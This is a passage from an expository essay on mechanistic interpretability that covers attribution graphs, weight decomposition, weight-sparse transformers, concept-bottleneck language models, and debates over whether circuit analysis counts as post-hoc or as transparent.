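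Replacing all the layers of units with the transcoder gives a replacement model, which keeps the original's attention heads. Ameisen and colleagues tested this on an 18-layer language model, using a transcoder with 10 million features, about 88 of them active per token. The replacement's most likely next token matched the original's for 50 percent of prompts. To leave out trivial cases, they used only prompts that the original had predicted correctly with less than 80 percent confidence. Even so, a replacement that gives a different answer on half of these prompts cannot by itself explain the original. The two models differ partly because errors in early layers compound in later ones.

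They therefore build a separate version for each prompt, called a local replacement model. At every layer and token, they add the difference between the transcoder's output and the real output as an error term. They also fix the attention patterns, which determine how much each token draws on earlier ones, at the original model's values. The local replacement model then gives exactly the same output as the original for that prompt. Because the error terms force this match, it isn't evidence that the two models compute the answer in the same way.

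With attention fixed, each feature's input is a sum of contributions from earlier features, error terms and the tokens of the prompt. The contribution from an earlier feature equals its value times the weight of the connection. Suppose a feature has a threshold of 0.8. An earlier feature with a value of 3 and a weight of 0.5 adds 1.5, and another with a value of 2 and a weight of −0.25 subtracts 0.5. The total of 1.0 is above the threshold, so the feature is active. An attribution graph shows these contributions as arrows from the tokens to the possible outputs. No arrows lead into the error terms, because the transcoder cannot account for them.

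Even a short prompt can produce millions of arrows, so a program removes the nodes with little influence on the output. This typically cuts the number of nodes tenfold and loses about 20 percent of the explained behavior. Researchers measure the loss with a completeness score, the share of influence on the important nodes that comes from the remaining features and tokens. For one prompt about an acronym, a graph with 236 nodes had a score of 0.87, one with 55 nodes had 0.70, and one with 27 nodes had 0.58. The researchers then label the features and group similar ones by hand.

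### The capital of the state containing Dallas

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025) applied the method to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model released in October 2024, using a transcoder with 30 million features. One prompt was "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", which the model completes with "Austin". The model might have reached this answer in two steps, from Dallas to Texas and then from Texas to its capital, or through a direct association between Dallas and Austin learned from its training text.

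In the graph, features for Dallas activate features for Texas. The Texas features combine with features for "capital" to activate a group of features that makes the model output "Austin". The graph also has a direct path from Dallas to Austin, so the model seems to use both routes at once.

The researchers then tested this on Claude itself. When they suppressed the Dallas features, the Texas features became less active but the features for saying a capital hardly changed, and the model produced the names of other state capitals. When they suppressed the features for saying a capital, it produced things that were not capitals. For the most persuasive test, they built a second graph for the same prompt with "Oakland" in place of "Dallas" and identified its features for California. They then suppressed the Texas features and activated the California ones on the Dallas prompt, and the model produced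 "Sacramento", which a direct association between Dallas and Austin would not explain.

Interventions do not always produce the result that an explanation predicts. Ameisen and colleagues examined how a model answers 36 + 59 and found one path that estimates the size of the sum and another that works out its last digit. Suppressing the feature for the 6 at the end of 36 changed the answer from 95 to 98, as if the model had added 9 to 9. By the same reasoning, suppressing the feature for the 9 in 59 should have given 92, but the model answered 91.

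Some of the agreement also comes from the method itself. In these experiments, the researchers fix the model's activations up to a chosen layer, so effects on features before that layer must match the graph. Ameisen and colleagues usually chose the layer where the effect was largest. Lindsey and colleagues consider changes in the model's actual output the most important evidence because those changes don't have this problem. Across many pairs of features, the influence shown in the graph had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the effect of removing the earlier feature from the real model. The replacement model predicted the effects of a change reasonably well one layer later, but much less accurately over more layers.

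Lindsey and colleagues report that the graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Even in the successful cases they published, they say, the graphs capture only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms. Anthropic announced a free version of the method in *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (May 2025), which other researchers can use on models whose weights are public.

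### How this differs from a local surrogate

Like LIME, which fits a short linear model to a black box's outputs near one input, the local replacement model uses a simpler substitute to explain one case. Neither method's explanation necessarily holds for other cases. Ameisen and colleagues compare their method to approximating a curve near a single point.

However, LIME's linear model only assigns weights to words. None of its parts correspond to steps inside the black box, so researchers can check only whether it predicts the black box's outputs. The transcoder learns to reproduce the output of every layer over a broad range of text, before anyone chooses a prompt. Researchers can therefore use its graph to form hypotheses about intermediate steps, such as that features for Texas come between "Dallas" and "Austin", and test them by changing those activations in the real network.

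This experiment partly answers Rudin's objection that a surrogate may agree with a black box for the wrong reasons. If the Texas features had played no part in Claude's calculation, swapping them for California features should not have produced "Sacramento". But the researchers tested only the most interesting groups of features, and most arrows in a graph remain untested.

The transcoder can also match the network's output while misrepresenting the steps that produce it. For a prompt asking for the country whose capital is Copenhagen, a simpler transcoder that handled each layer separately showed a chain of seven steps between features for Copenhagen. The cross-layer transcoder replaced the chain with features at the first layer. This makes the graph much easier to read, but misdescribes the network if it really builds up its representation of Copenhagen step by step.

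### Doubts about sparse features

Some of the method's failures come from what it leaves out. Given the prompt "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", the model continues with "Sally". The graph shows that "Sally" came from the earlier "Sally", but not why the model attended to that word. Earlier work had already explained that attention heads find a previous occurrence of the current word, "Aunt", and copy the word that followed it. When Ameisen and colleagues analysed a request for malicious software written in scrambled capitals, almost all the nodes on the scrambled words were error terms, so the graph could not show what had led the model to refuse.

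The features may also be the wrong parts. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Claude completes with "during" and found no feature that was active on all of them, though a feature for saying "during" should be. Each feature covered only some of the prompts, and larger transcoders produced narrower features, a problem called feature splitting. In a related problem, feature absorption, a general feature is inactive on cases that a more specific feature covers, so a feature for American cities may end up leaving out New York and Los Angeles. Labels can be wrong too. From example texts alone, the researchers thought that a feature represented any sum ending in 5, when it was actually for adding numbers that end in 6 and 9. They could discover the mistake because they could test every two-digit addition, but nobody can test every case of something like a refusal.

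In March 2025 Google DeepMind's interpretability team reported on its attempt to detect harmful intent in users' requests. Simple classifiers trained directly on the model's activations did better on unfamiliar kinds of request than classifiers that used a sparse autoencoder's features, and the team gave research on sparse autoencoders a lower priority. Kenny Peng and his co-authors later replied that such results concern concepts researchers already know how to label, and that autoencoders are more useful for discovering concepts nobody had thought to look for. This fits the evidence, since a classifier for harmful requests needs labelled examples and an autoencoder does not. But this defence of autoencoders no longer rests on the claim that their features are the network's real working parts.

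### Taking the weights apart

Other researchers also try to reverse engineer language models, but they break the network's weights into parts. Transcoders compute differently from the original network. Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, argue that this makes it hard to relate transcoder features to the network's weights, to edit the weights with predictable results, or to know how the network would behave on other kinds of text. *Decomposition of Small Transformer Models* (2025) similarly argues that if training stores a network's mechanisms in its weights, researchers should look for them there.

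Their method splits each weight matrix into a sum of very simple matrices, each of which reads one direction in the activations and writes one direction. In an invented example with rows separated by semicolons,

[2, 3; 2, −3] = [2, 0; 2, 0] + [0, 3; 0, −3]

The first part of the matrix responds only to the first input, and the second part only to the second input. For an input of (5, 0), the first part alone gives (10, 10), the same as the whole matrix, so researchers can delete the second part without changing the result.

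Training searches for parts that add up to the original weights, with as few as possible needed for any one input. An earlier method compared whole sets of weights and needed too much memory for large networks. *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (2025) reduced the memory needed by using these simple matrices. It tests whether parts are unnecessary by deleting random combinations of them, wholly or partly. Bushnaq and colleagues instead choose the combinations whose deletion does the most damage. This is a stricter version of the test that Wang and colleagues' circuit failed, in which a search for the worst set of heads revealed a large gap.

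Bushnaq and colleagues split the weights of a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters into parts. They report that the parts were about as easy to interpret as transcoder features and less prone to splitting into narrower ones. Some parts span several attention heads, so methods that study one head at a time would miss them. As a proof of concept, the researchers edited the weights by hand to change how the model predicts emotions. The parts are closer to being pieces of the actual network than transcoder features are, but the model was very small by 2026 standards. The researchers list other limitations, including that they still know little about how the parts interact through the network's non-linear steps.

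### More limited goals

In December 2025 Google DeepMind's interpretability team, led by Neel Nanda, who had worked on the modular addition network, announced that it had moved away from trying to fully reverse engineer networks. The team would instead choose problems that matter directly for the safety of advanced AI, use whatever method worked, and judge progress by results on measurable tasks. Under this approach, a simple classifier that catches harmful requests counts as a success even if nobody knows how the model represents harm.

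Leo Gao, a researcher at OpenAI, replied that reports of the ambitious programme's failure were exaggerated. He thought researchers were finding simpler circuits that passed stricter tests, and that understanding how networks work would be more useful in the long run than tools for particular tasks. His evidence included networks his group had trained so that most of their weights are zero.

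## Training networks so that their circuits can be read

Leo Gao's group at OpenAI combined the approach Rudin favors, constraining a model before training, with the one Nanda favors, analyzing a network afterwards. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (Gao, Rajaram et al., 2025), they describe training language models with most of the weights fixed at zero, hoping that each unit would do only a few things if it had only a few connections. They then searched the trained models for circuits.

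The models resemble GPT-2 and learned to predict Python code. After every training step, a program kept the largest weights in each matrix, by magnitude, and set the rest to zero. Keeping two weights out of four, for example, would change (0.9, −0.05, 0.02, −1.3) to (0.9, 0, 0, −1.3). A zeroed weight could return if the next step made it large enough. The program gradually kept fewer weights over the first half of training, until only about one in 1,000 was nonzero in the sparsest models. The networks could then be made wider without adding nonzero weights, which gave concepts more room to have units of their own.

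### A circuit with nine connections

The researchers wrote 20 small tasks in which the model must choose between two continuations. To find the circuit for a task, they use a separate program that can switch each node on or off. A node is a single unit or one of the channels through which layers read and write information, and a node that is off keeps its average activation whatever the input. The program chooses which nodes to leave on by minimising the task loss plus a penalty for each of them. It searches for the smallest circuit with a loss of 0.15, which corresponds to a probability of about 86 percent for the right continuation.

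Across the tasks, circuits in a sparse model had about one-sixteenth as many connections as circuits in a dense model with a similar loss on ordinary code. When the researchers disabled only the nodes in a task's circuit, the sparse model did badly on that task.

One circuit, with 12 nodes and 9 connections, closes Python strings, which must end with the same kind of quotation mark, single or double, that opened them. Two units in the first layer respond to the opening mark. One is active for either kind of mark, and the other is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one. An attention head in a later layer compares a query from the current token with a key from each earlier token, and copies values from the tokens that match. The first unit supplies the key and the second supplies the value. The query is nearly constant, so the head attends to the opening mark and copies its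 type. With invented values of +2 for a double mark and −2 for a single one, and 0.95 of the attention on the opening mark, the head would output +1.9 or −1.9. A positive output favours a closing double mark, and a negative output favours a single one.

The four main components of this circuit have nine connections within it and 41 to the rest of the network. The researchers found that some nodes had the same meaning throughout the training data, but others did not.

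A circuit for nested lists allowed a more demanding test. The model has to close a list with one bracket or two, depending on the nesting. It averages a signal for open brackets over all the tokens so far, and a later attention head checks whether the average is above a threshold. If each open bracket counts as 1, two of them in 10 tokens average 0.2 and one averages 0.1. But two in 20 tokens also average 0.1, so the model should close a long nested list as if it were flat. The full model made this mistake on long lists, and so did dense models of similar ability. The researchers also got the sparse model to close a flat list with two brackets by putting unmatched open brackets in a comment before it. Few people would have guessed from the task alone that a longer list would cause an error, so predicting it correctly is better evidence for the circuit than Wang and colleagues had when they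 repeated a name.

### Circuits that misdescribe the model

The search for the smallest circuit may also find one that the model doesn't use, because disabling the right nodes can apparently produce a behavior that the model never learned. In *Weight sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful* (2026), Jacob Drori repeated the experiment on models trained on simple stories. The sparse models usually had smaller circuits, as OpenAI had found. Drori then ran the search on a nonsense task, predicting "is" after a man's name and "when" after a woman's. It found a circuit of about 30 nodes that was right more than 95 percent of the time. The sensible version, predicting "he" or "she", needed about 10 nodes.

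In another task, the model had to continue a sentence such as "when Leo was at the store, Mia urged" with the pronoun for the person named first, here "him". Drori searched for circuits using only pairs of opposite gender. The full model also did well when both people had the same gender, giving the right pronoun an average probability of 0.81. Many of the circuits gave it a probability near zero on these same-gender pairs, as a circuit would if it read the second name and chose the opposite gender. Some nodes also changed their meaning, including one that was active for men's names in the full model and for women's names in the circuit.

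Drori thinks these results are evidence against the pruning method but don't show whether sparse training is a good idea. He set disabled nodes to zero, whereas OpenAI used averages, and he suspects that averages would have given more faithful circuits. Those circuits would also have been larger, at around 100 nodes for a choice between "he" and "she". Gao and colleagues acknowledge that their circuits don't fully pass a stricter test, in which disabled nodes take values from other inputs. Until somebody repeats the comparison with such a test, the sixteenfold difference is best read as a result about circuits found in this way.

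Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, avoided choosing tasks. They removed one weight at a time, recorded where the model's predictions changed most, and had a language model write a short rule for when the weight matters. They then restored the weight only where the rule holds and calculated

recovery = 1 − (loss with the weight restored there − normal loss) / (loss without the weight − normal loss)

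Suppose the normal loss is 2.000 and removing a weight raises it to 2.010. If restoring the weight only on tokens where the rule holds lowers the loss to 2.002, the recovery is 0.8. Restoring it only on the other tokens should help little, and a loss of 2.009 would mean a recovery of 0.1. The rule passes if the first recovery is at least 0.75, the second is at most 0.25, and the rule holds for no more than half of the tokens.

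The researchers sampled nonzero weights from the layers of ordinary units and checked the rules on new text. In OpenAI's sparse model, 15 percent of the weights passed reliably, compared with 9.6 percent in a sparse model by Drori, 1.5 percent in a dense model with the same design, and 0.4 percent in a standard dense model. So sparse training makes single weights easier to describe, but most of the nonzero ones still have no short description. A passing rule also describes only when a weight matters, not what it contributes.

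### The cost, and a link to dense models

Making a model sparser while keeping its size the same gave smaller circuits and worse predictions. Making the model wider with the same number of nonzero weights gave smaller circuits and better predictions, but the researchers had trouble keeping models readable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. They estimate that a sparse model needs 100 to 1,000 times as much computation to train and run as a dense model of similar ability.

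Much of this inefficiency comes from the hardware. Graphics chips are fastest at multiplying solid blocks of numbers, but the nonzero weights in these networks are scattered. On Nvidia's H100 chip, the parts built for solid blocks do about 989 trillion operations a second, while the parts that can handle scattered numbers do about 60 trillion. Gao and colleagues therefore think it is infeasible to train the most capable models this way. They would like to build a series of readable models up to the level of GPT-3, a language model from 2020, and look for the same circuits in larger networks.

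They also tried to connect a sparse model to an existing dense one. Before each attention layer and each layer of units, they added a "bridge", a pair of simple functions that translate the dense model's activations into the sparse model's and back. They trained the bridges and the sparse model together, so that a calculation could start in either model, switch to the other once and still produce the dense model's predictions.

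The bridges let the researchers change one readable channel in the sparse model and translate the change into the dense model. In the quotation task, they gave the model a string that opened with a double quotation mark and set the channel for quotation mark type to its value for a single mark. The dense model's probability of closing with a single mark rose steeply. In another task, a line of code ending in "return True" should be followed by a new line, while "while True" needs a colon. Changing the relevant channel made the dense model more likely to produce a colon, though the effect was weaker than in the quotation task. These experiments indicate that the dense model uses something corresponding to each channel, but not that it computes its answer with the same connections. The researchers describe the results as preliminary.

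In OpenAI's *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* (2025), the company acknowledges that large parts of even the sparse models' computation remain uninterpreted.

### Concept bottlenecks

A concept bottleneck model makes its prediction from concepts that people chose in advance. For example, a network that grades arthritis in knee X-rays might first estimate bone spurs and narrowing of the joint on a scale from 0 to 1, and then calculate

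grade = 0.5 + 1.5 × spurs + 2 × narrowing

A doctor can read this formula and correct a wrong estimate of the spurs, but she can't tell how the network got the estimate from the pixels. Training requires examples labelled with the concepts as well as the grades, and the model loses any useful information that the concepts don't cover. Some later designs therefore add a side channel for that information.

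Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, describe a language model of this kind called Steerling-8B. Their team, Guide Labs, built a program that labelled more than a trillion tokens of text with over 33,000 concepts, ranging from broad subjects such as sports to features of style such as sarcasm. They inserted a layer of concepts between the transformer and the step that scores possible output tokens. The score of a token y is

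score(y) = φ₁(y) + φ₂(y) + … + φₙ(y) + ρ(y)

where φ₁(y) is the contribution of the first concept, and so on, and ρ(y) is the residual, the part that belongs to no concept. Suppose the score of "goal" is 2.1 from sports, −0.3 from finance and 0.9 from the residual, or 2.7 in total. Removing the sports contribution lowers it to exactly 0.6. This is exact, unlike LIME's estimates, because the sum is the calculation that the network performs.

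Some methods delete words to see which ones matter, but the network may never have been trained on text with gaps. Steerling-8B's training also deals with this problem, because the model learned by filling in masked tokens.

However, the labels may be incomplete. In an example from Madsen, Ismail and colleagues, the variable for sports also carries hidden information about gender. The sum would still correctly predict the effect of changing the variable, but the variable's label would mislead people about the reason for it. The transformer that decides which concepts are present is also as opaque as any other. If it mistakes a tax form for a football report, a user can see the mistake in the contributions but not its cause. Rudin's bird classifier has the same limit. The team says it does not claim that people can understand the entire model.

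### Other designs and the performance gap

*Towards Intrinsic Interpretability of Large Language Models* (Gao, Meng and colleagues, 2026), a survey from a group unconnected with OpenAI's, uses five principles to classify the designs that researchers are trying. It counts a design as intrinsically interpretable if its readable parts lie on the path from input to output, so that changing one of them changes the output.

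| Principle | Example | What people can inspect | Drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Functional transparency | Additive models | The curve for each input | Less flexible |
| Concept alignment | Concept bottlenecks | Contributions of named concepts | Needs labels, may lose information |
| Representational decomposability | Backpack language models | Fixed senses of each word | May miss meanings that depend on combinations |
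| Explicit modularization | Mixtures of experts | Which module handles an input | Choosing modules complicates training |
| Latent sparsity | Weight-sparse transformers | The few connections of each unit | Hard to scale |

A Backpack model gives each word several fixed vectors, one for each sense, and forms its output from a weighted sum of them. People can inspect or edit a sense, but an attention calculation sets the weights using the whole text. A mixture of experts sends each input to a few of its many modules. Developers usually adopt this design for efficiency, and a module need not specialise in a subject that people would recognise.

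The survey also reports that researchers have tested most of these designs only at small or moderate scale and mostly judge them by stand-ins for interpretability such as sparsity, which doesn't guarantee that a part of the network has a meaning.

*Locate, Steer, and Improve* (January 2026) still described models that are interpretable by design as typically worse than black boxes on large, complex tasks. Two later results narrow the gap. In *Scaling Interpretable Transformers with Parity Bottleneck Layers*, Mack, Tou and colleagues (2026) limited a model's activations but left its weights dense. Before each layer of units, their network represents its state with a few features from a long list, much as a sparse autoencoder would, and passes only this representation to the layer. It saves memory by computing the features' directions from a fixed formula instead of storing them. A version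 with 1.3 billion parameters needed 20 billion tokens of training to match a dense model trained on 3 billion. Including the extra work per token, the researchers estimate that it takes 8 to 14 times as much computation to train. Both models were weak, though, choosing the right ending for fewer than 39 percent of the passages in HellaSwag, a multiple-choice test with four options, so the ratio might be different for models trained to a useful level.

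Steerling-8B is much larger. Its developers, Madsen, Ismail and colleagues, report that it came within about 10 percent of the average benchmark score of open models of similar size that had used 2 to 16 times as much computation. They also report that in smaller experiments, the penalty from adding the concept layer did not grow with scale. The penalty is small partly because the constraint applies to a single layer near the output, which has about 4 percent of the parameters. OpenAI constrained nearly every weight and had a far larger penalty.

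### Lipton's three properties

None of these language models is simulatable as a whole. At ten seconds per multiplication, a person would need more than three years to work through ten million nonzero weights for one token. However, a person can simulate how the model closes a string in a minute by running the circuit for quotation marks, provided the circuit is faithful.

The constraints mainly improve decomposability. In a weight-sparse model, more of the individual weights have a role that can be described, which comes close to meeting Lipton's definition of decomposability. A concept bottleneck gives meanings to the terms of one sum but doesn't make the parameters before it easier to interpret.

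Algorithmic transparency is no better in these networks than in other deep networks. In the design of Madsen, Ismail and colleagues, only the list of concepts and the form of the sum stay the same from one training run to the next. Gao and colleagues chose their training settings by trial and error. They also found a bug that made some weights sparse too abruptly in the middle of training, but left it in because fixing it seemed to make the models slightly worse.

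## Where circuit analysis falls in the scheme

Nanda and colleagues worked out how their network adds, and this kind of understanding is what Lipton meant by transparency. But like people who use LIME, they started from a trained network that nobody had designed to be readable. Writers who have tried to classify circuit analysis disagree about which fact matters more.

### Post-hoc, separate or in between

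In their April 2026 survey of interpretable designs for language models, Gao and colleagues count circuit analysis as post-hoc. They group sparse autoencoders and causal interventions such as ablation with LIME and SHAP because all of these apply outside tools to a trained, fixed model. They think post-hoc methods share the basic weakness of relying on approximations instead of the model's own computation. A sparse autoencoder, for example, does not reproduce a layer's activations exactly. They grant that interventions are more faithful because they act on the network's own parts, but the results are so detailed that researchers struggle to combine them into an account of the model's overall behavior.

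This seems to conflict with the survey's own test for whether a model is interpretable by design, which is that its readable parts lie on the path from input to output. An autoencoder's features fail this test because the autoencoder is a separate network. But the ten directions that Nanda and colleagues found in the addition network's units pass, because the network can't add without them. Gao and colleagues could reply that nobody built those directions in. The main criterion would then be whether a designer made the parts readable, and their position on the path would be secondary.

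In a 2025 paper on the philosophy of mechanistic interpretability, Ayonrinde and Jaburi call the field a third variety of interpretability, distinct from interpretability by design and post-hoc explanation. They describe post-hoc explanations as accounts that seem to correlate with a model's behavior, some of which may be just-so stories. In their view, circuit analysis has a definite target because a trained network already contains the steps it uses to reach its answers. They call an idealised account of those steps the network's ur-explanation, from the German prefix meaning "original".

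Kadem and Zheng (2026), in *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention*, also separate mechanistic research, which includes circuit analysis, from transparency and post-hoc explanation. They write that post-hoc methods explain individual predictions, while mechanistic research investigates how a model solves a whole class of problems. They also distinguish the two by the evidence researchers use. They count disabling an attention head and measuring the effect as mechanistic, but looking at which words the head attends to as post-hoc, because the attention pattern may not affect the output. They cite experiments in which very different attention patterns led to the same predictions, and others in which removing the words with the most attention often changed little.

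But LIME also intervenes, by deleting words and recording the new outputs, so intervention alone can't be the difference. Ablation can also show that a head matters without showing what it does. Kadem and Zheng describe a study that ablated each of BERT's 144 heads and found that most contributed very little. This ranks the heads by importance but doesn't describe an algorithm. Kadem and Zheng acknowledge that their categories overlap and that one technique may serve different purposes.

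*From Mechanistic to Compositional Interpretability* (Gauderis, Dooms and colleagues, 2026) places mechanistic research on a spectrum between post-hoc methods and models that are readable by design. Post-hoc methods such as saliency maps reveal little about a model's internal mechanisms, while models that are readable by design require changes to the architecture or training. Mechanistic research examines the mechanisms without requiring those changes, but its current methods only approximate the computation. Ayonrinde also co-wrote this paper, so he has helped describe the field both as a third variety and as a point between the other two.

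### Criteria for a mechanistic explanation

Ayonrinde and Jaburi give four criteria that an explanation of a neural network must meet to count as mechanistic:

- It is model-level, meaning that it explains the network and not the larger system around it. The network only assigns probabilities to the next token, and the system picks one and may add tools or other models. Reading a chain of thought explains the system, so Ayonrinde and Jaburi leave it out.
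- It is ontic, meaning that it refers to things that really exist. If someone says that a pen fell off a desk because the aether pushed it, the explanation names a cause, but there is no aether.
- It is causal-mechanistic, meaning that it follows the causes step by step without gaps. Saying that a heated rod expands because all metals do so cites a law. Saying that its atoms vibrate harder and move farther apart describes a mechanism.
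- It is falsifiable, meaning that a test could show it to be wrong.

These criteria exclude LIME, because a weight on a word doesn't refer to any step inside the network. But a rule list would meet all four, so only the restriction to neural networks excludes it. Someone who explains an arrest prediction by going through the three-rule list refers to real parts of the model, follows every step, and makes a claim that anyone can test by changing the defendant's age. The criteria therefore separate circuit analysis from post-hoc explanation but not from interpretability by design.

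Ayonrinde and Jaburi judge such explanations by explanatory faithfulness, or how closely an explanation's intermediate steps match the model's activations over a given set of inputs. Suppose a network adds two numbers in its first layer and doubles the sum in its second. For 3 and 4, its activations are 7 and then 14. Someone might explain it as doubling each number first and then adding, which would give 6 and 8, and then 14. This explanation always gives the right output, so it is behaviorally faithful, but it is wrong about how the network works.

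Anyone can get a perfect score on this standard by printing every calculation the network performs on an input. Ayonrinde and Jaburi call this trace the straightforward explanation, and point out that it is a formal proof that the network gives its output for that input. But the trace explains very little. For the addition network, it would be a very long list of multiplications with no indication of what they are for. Ayonrinde and Jaburi therefore also want explanations to be short. In their view, explaining something means compressing it in a way that helps people understand it, and the explanation should also cover new cases.

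Lipton's simulatability requires that a person be able to work through a step-by-step trace of the model's computation in reasonable time. For a small decision tree, the trace is three or four questions long and makes a good explanation. A neural network's trace is just as exact but far too long to help anyone.

Gauderis and colleagues express the same trade-off as a sum:

total length = length of the explanation + length of the corrections needed to recover the model's behavior

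A full trace needs no corrections but is very long. The statement that a component is "a mathematical function" is true and short, but its corrections would have to contain nearly everything about the component. One recommendation is to choose the shortest explanation whose error stays below a limit the user sets.

### Several meanings of "mechanistic"

Writers also disagree about which research the word covers. In *Mechanistic?*, Saphra and Wiegreffe (2024) identify four uses. The last column of the table applies each of them to a small classifier trained on a language model's activations to detect, say, whether a sentence is in the past tense.

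| Use | What it covers | Does it cover the classifier? |
|---|---|---|
| Narrow technical | Research that finds the causal mechanisms inside a network | Only if interventions show that the model uses what the classifier detects |
| Broad technical | Any research that describes a model's activations or weights | Yes |
| Narrow cultural | Research from the mechanistic interpretability community | Depends on who trained it |
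| Broad cultural | Any research on AI interpretability, especially of language models | Yes |

The narrow cultural use of "mechanistic interpretability" describes the researchers and not their methods, and Saphra and Wiegreffe trace it to the history of the field. Chris Olah coined the term and first used it publicly in 2020. He has since confirmed that he wanted to distinguish circuit analysis from saliency methods, which many researchers had begun to doubt. That original contrast was close to Lipton's, because a saliency map and a circuit both come from a trained network, but only the circuit is meant to show how the network works.

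Around 2021, Olah's colleagues turned from image classifiers to language models, which other researchers had been studying for years. Those researchers already had a popular workshop, first held in 2018, and had related models' behavior to single units, layers and attention heads. According to *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025), many of them criticised the newcomers for rediscovering existing methods. The newcomers replied that their detailed explanations of mechanisms gave deeper insight.

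There is good reason to call the field post-hoc if "mechanistic" is used in the broad technical sense, because much of the research this covers finds only that some activations correlate with some property. There is much less reason to if the word is used in the narrow technical sense. Some researchers want an even narrower definition that requires a complete causal path from the model's input to its output. Saphra and Wiegreffe point out that this would exclude most early mechanistic research, including the well-known finding that certain attention heads copy whatever followed an earlier occurrence of the current token. That finding doesn't explain how the model recognises that the text is repeating.

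Ayonrinde and Jaburi require a causal chain without gaps, which is almost as strict. An attribution graph has a gap wherever an error term stands in for something the transcoder missed, and it takes the attention patterns as given. Even the best-known studies of commercial language models would only partly meet a literal reading of the requirement.

### How the dividing line moved

Writers who classify circuit analysis also work from two versions of the scheme, one based on what a person learns and the other on when the explanation is made. Lipton divided interpretability by whether a person learns the mechanism or some other useful information. He counted a product recommender as post-hoc even though it learns its explanatory topics during training, in alternation with its ratings. However, he also listed the ability to interpret opaque models after the fact as an advantage of post-hoc explanation.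 Since "post hoc" is Latin for "after this", readers could easily take the name to be about timing.

*Interpretable machine learning* (Murdoch, Singh and colleagues, 2019) divided the methods by the stage at which they apply. Model-based interpretability means constraining the form of a model so that what it has learned is easy to see. Post-hoc interpretability means extracting information from a trained model. The paper classed simulatability, which Lipton had treated as a kind of transparency, as a subgroup of the model-based methods.

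Murdoch and colleagues had a practical reason for this division. They distinguish predictive accuracy, how well the model fits the data, from descriptive accuracy, how well an interpretation captures what the model learned. Both kinds of method aim to improve descriptive accuracy, but constraining a model can lower its predictive accuracy, while analysing it after training cannot. This matters to a developer deciding what to build. By the same reasoning, circuit analysis is post-hoc because it leaves the network's predictions unchanged.

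Rudin draws a similar line. Madsen and colleagues, in their 2024 paper on new paradigms, call the two sides intrinsic and post-hoc, and cite Lipton for the pair. They define an intrinsic explanation as part of the model's architecture, and a post-hoc explanation as one produced after training, for a model that was built without regard for explanation. Ayonrinde and Jaburi also cite Lipton for the division between interpretability by design and post-hoc interpretability, although his first category was transparency, which a model can have even if nobody designed it to be readable.

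Surveys show the same shift. *A Meta Survey of Quality Evaluation Criteria in Explanation Methods* (2022) combines the two versions in one phrase, "transparency through inherently interpretable models". The review *Interpretability of machine learning based prediction models in healthcare* (2020) lists the division between intrinsic and post-hoc methods alongside a division between methods applied before, during and after building a model.

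*A Categorisation of Post-hoc Explanations for Predictive Models* (2019) keeps Lipton's two categories but describes post-hoc explanation as uncovering the importance of a model's parameters. Lipton had counted that aim under transparency, and he said the division was not absolute because some post-hoc techniques also pursue it. His caveat applies well to ablation, which is done after training and measures the importance of a network's parts.

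The two versions of the distinction classify the usual examples the same way. A rule list is readable by design and shows its mechanism, while LIME is applied after training and does not show the model's mechanism. Circuit analysis is applied after training but looks for the mechanism, so it counts as post-hoc under the version based on timing and as transparency under the version based on mechanism.

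### Combining the two lines

Using both lines at once gives four combinations. The table below is a reconstruction, and none of the writers discussed here draws it.

| | Built in before or during training | Obtained after training |
|---|---|---|
| **People learn the mechanism** | Rule list | Reverse-engineered addition network |
| **People learn something else about the model** | Model trained to output a written rationale | LIME |

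Suppose a lender trains a network to output a decision, such as "refuse", along with a written rationale, such as "The applicant's income is too low for this loan." The rationale is part of the model's design, but it need not show how the network reached its decision. Madsen and colleagues call such systems self-explaining models. They point out that the network learns to imitate rationales written by people who could not see how it works, so training makes its rationales convincing without making them faithful. They add that a faithful rationale is possible in principle, since the same weights produce the decision and the explanation. Models that write out their reasoning before answering are harder to classify as transparent or post-hoc, because the text is also a step in the computation.

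Once writers had merged the two distinctions, "by design" referred to the rule list's cell and "post-hoc" to LIME's. The other two cells had no name, and researchers have since proposed a new category for each. Ayonrinde and Jaburi's third variety covers the cell with the addition network. Madsen and colleagues suggest three new paradigms beyond the intrinsic and the post-hoc, and one of them, self-explaining models, covers the cell with the written rationale. Lipton's original division needs neither new category, because the addition network would fall under transparency and the written rationale under text explanations.

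The table doesn't settle every case. OpenAI constrains its weight-sparse transformers during training, but researchers find each circuit afterwards with a pruning program. Gao and colleagues classify these models as intrinsic in their survey, although running the same program on an ordinary network would be a post-hoc method by their definition. Attribution graphs clearly belong in the right-hand column, but their row depends on how much of the graph matches the network's own steps. The upper and lower rows therefore differ in degree, as Lipton's caveat implies.

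The classification matters because people attach judgments to the names. Rudin's objection to surrogates applies to LIME, but it applies only weakly to Nanda and colleagues' account of addition, which predicts what happens inside the network and held up in ablation experiments. Calling both "post-hoc" makes the objection seem to apply equally to both. Calling the addition network transparent can also mislead, because it suggests the certainty of a rule list. A rule list's explanation is the calculation itself, whereas researchers have to show by experiment that their account of a trained network matches its calculation, and they may be wrong.

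### What the third variety assumes

Unlike a developer who trains a rule list, a researcher who opens a trained network can only hope that the result will be readable. Ayonrinde and Jaburi call this hope the Principle of Explanatory Optimism. The strong form holds that people can understand everything that is important for the behavior of an intelligent system, and the weak form holds that they can understand most of it. Both forms are limited to a class of systems that Ayonrinde and Jaburi leave to future work to define. The principle would be false if networks relied heavily on what they call alien concepts, which people could not grasp even with a good explanation. Ayonrinde and Jaburi offer no argument that the principle is true, but they say that if someone disproved the weak form, researchers in the field should consider changing direction.

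But the claim that circuit analysis is a distinct variety of interpretability doesn't depend on the principle. One example is enough to establish the category, and the addition network is one. Ayonrinde and Jaburi cite it as an example of an explanatorily faithful account, and it would remain one even if nobody ever understood a large language model. The principle matters to the question of how many networks the method can explain, and how much of each.

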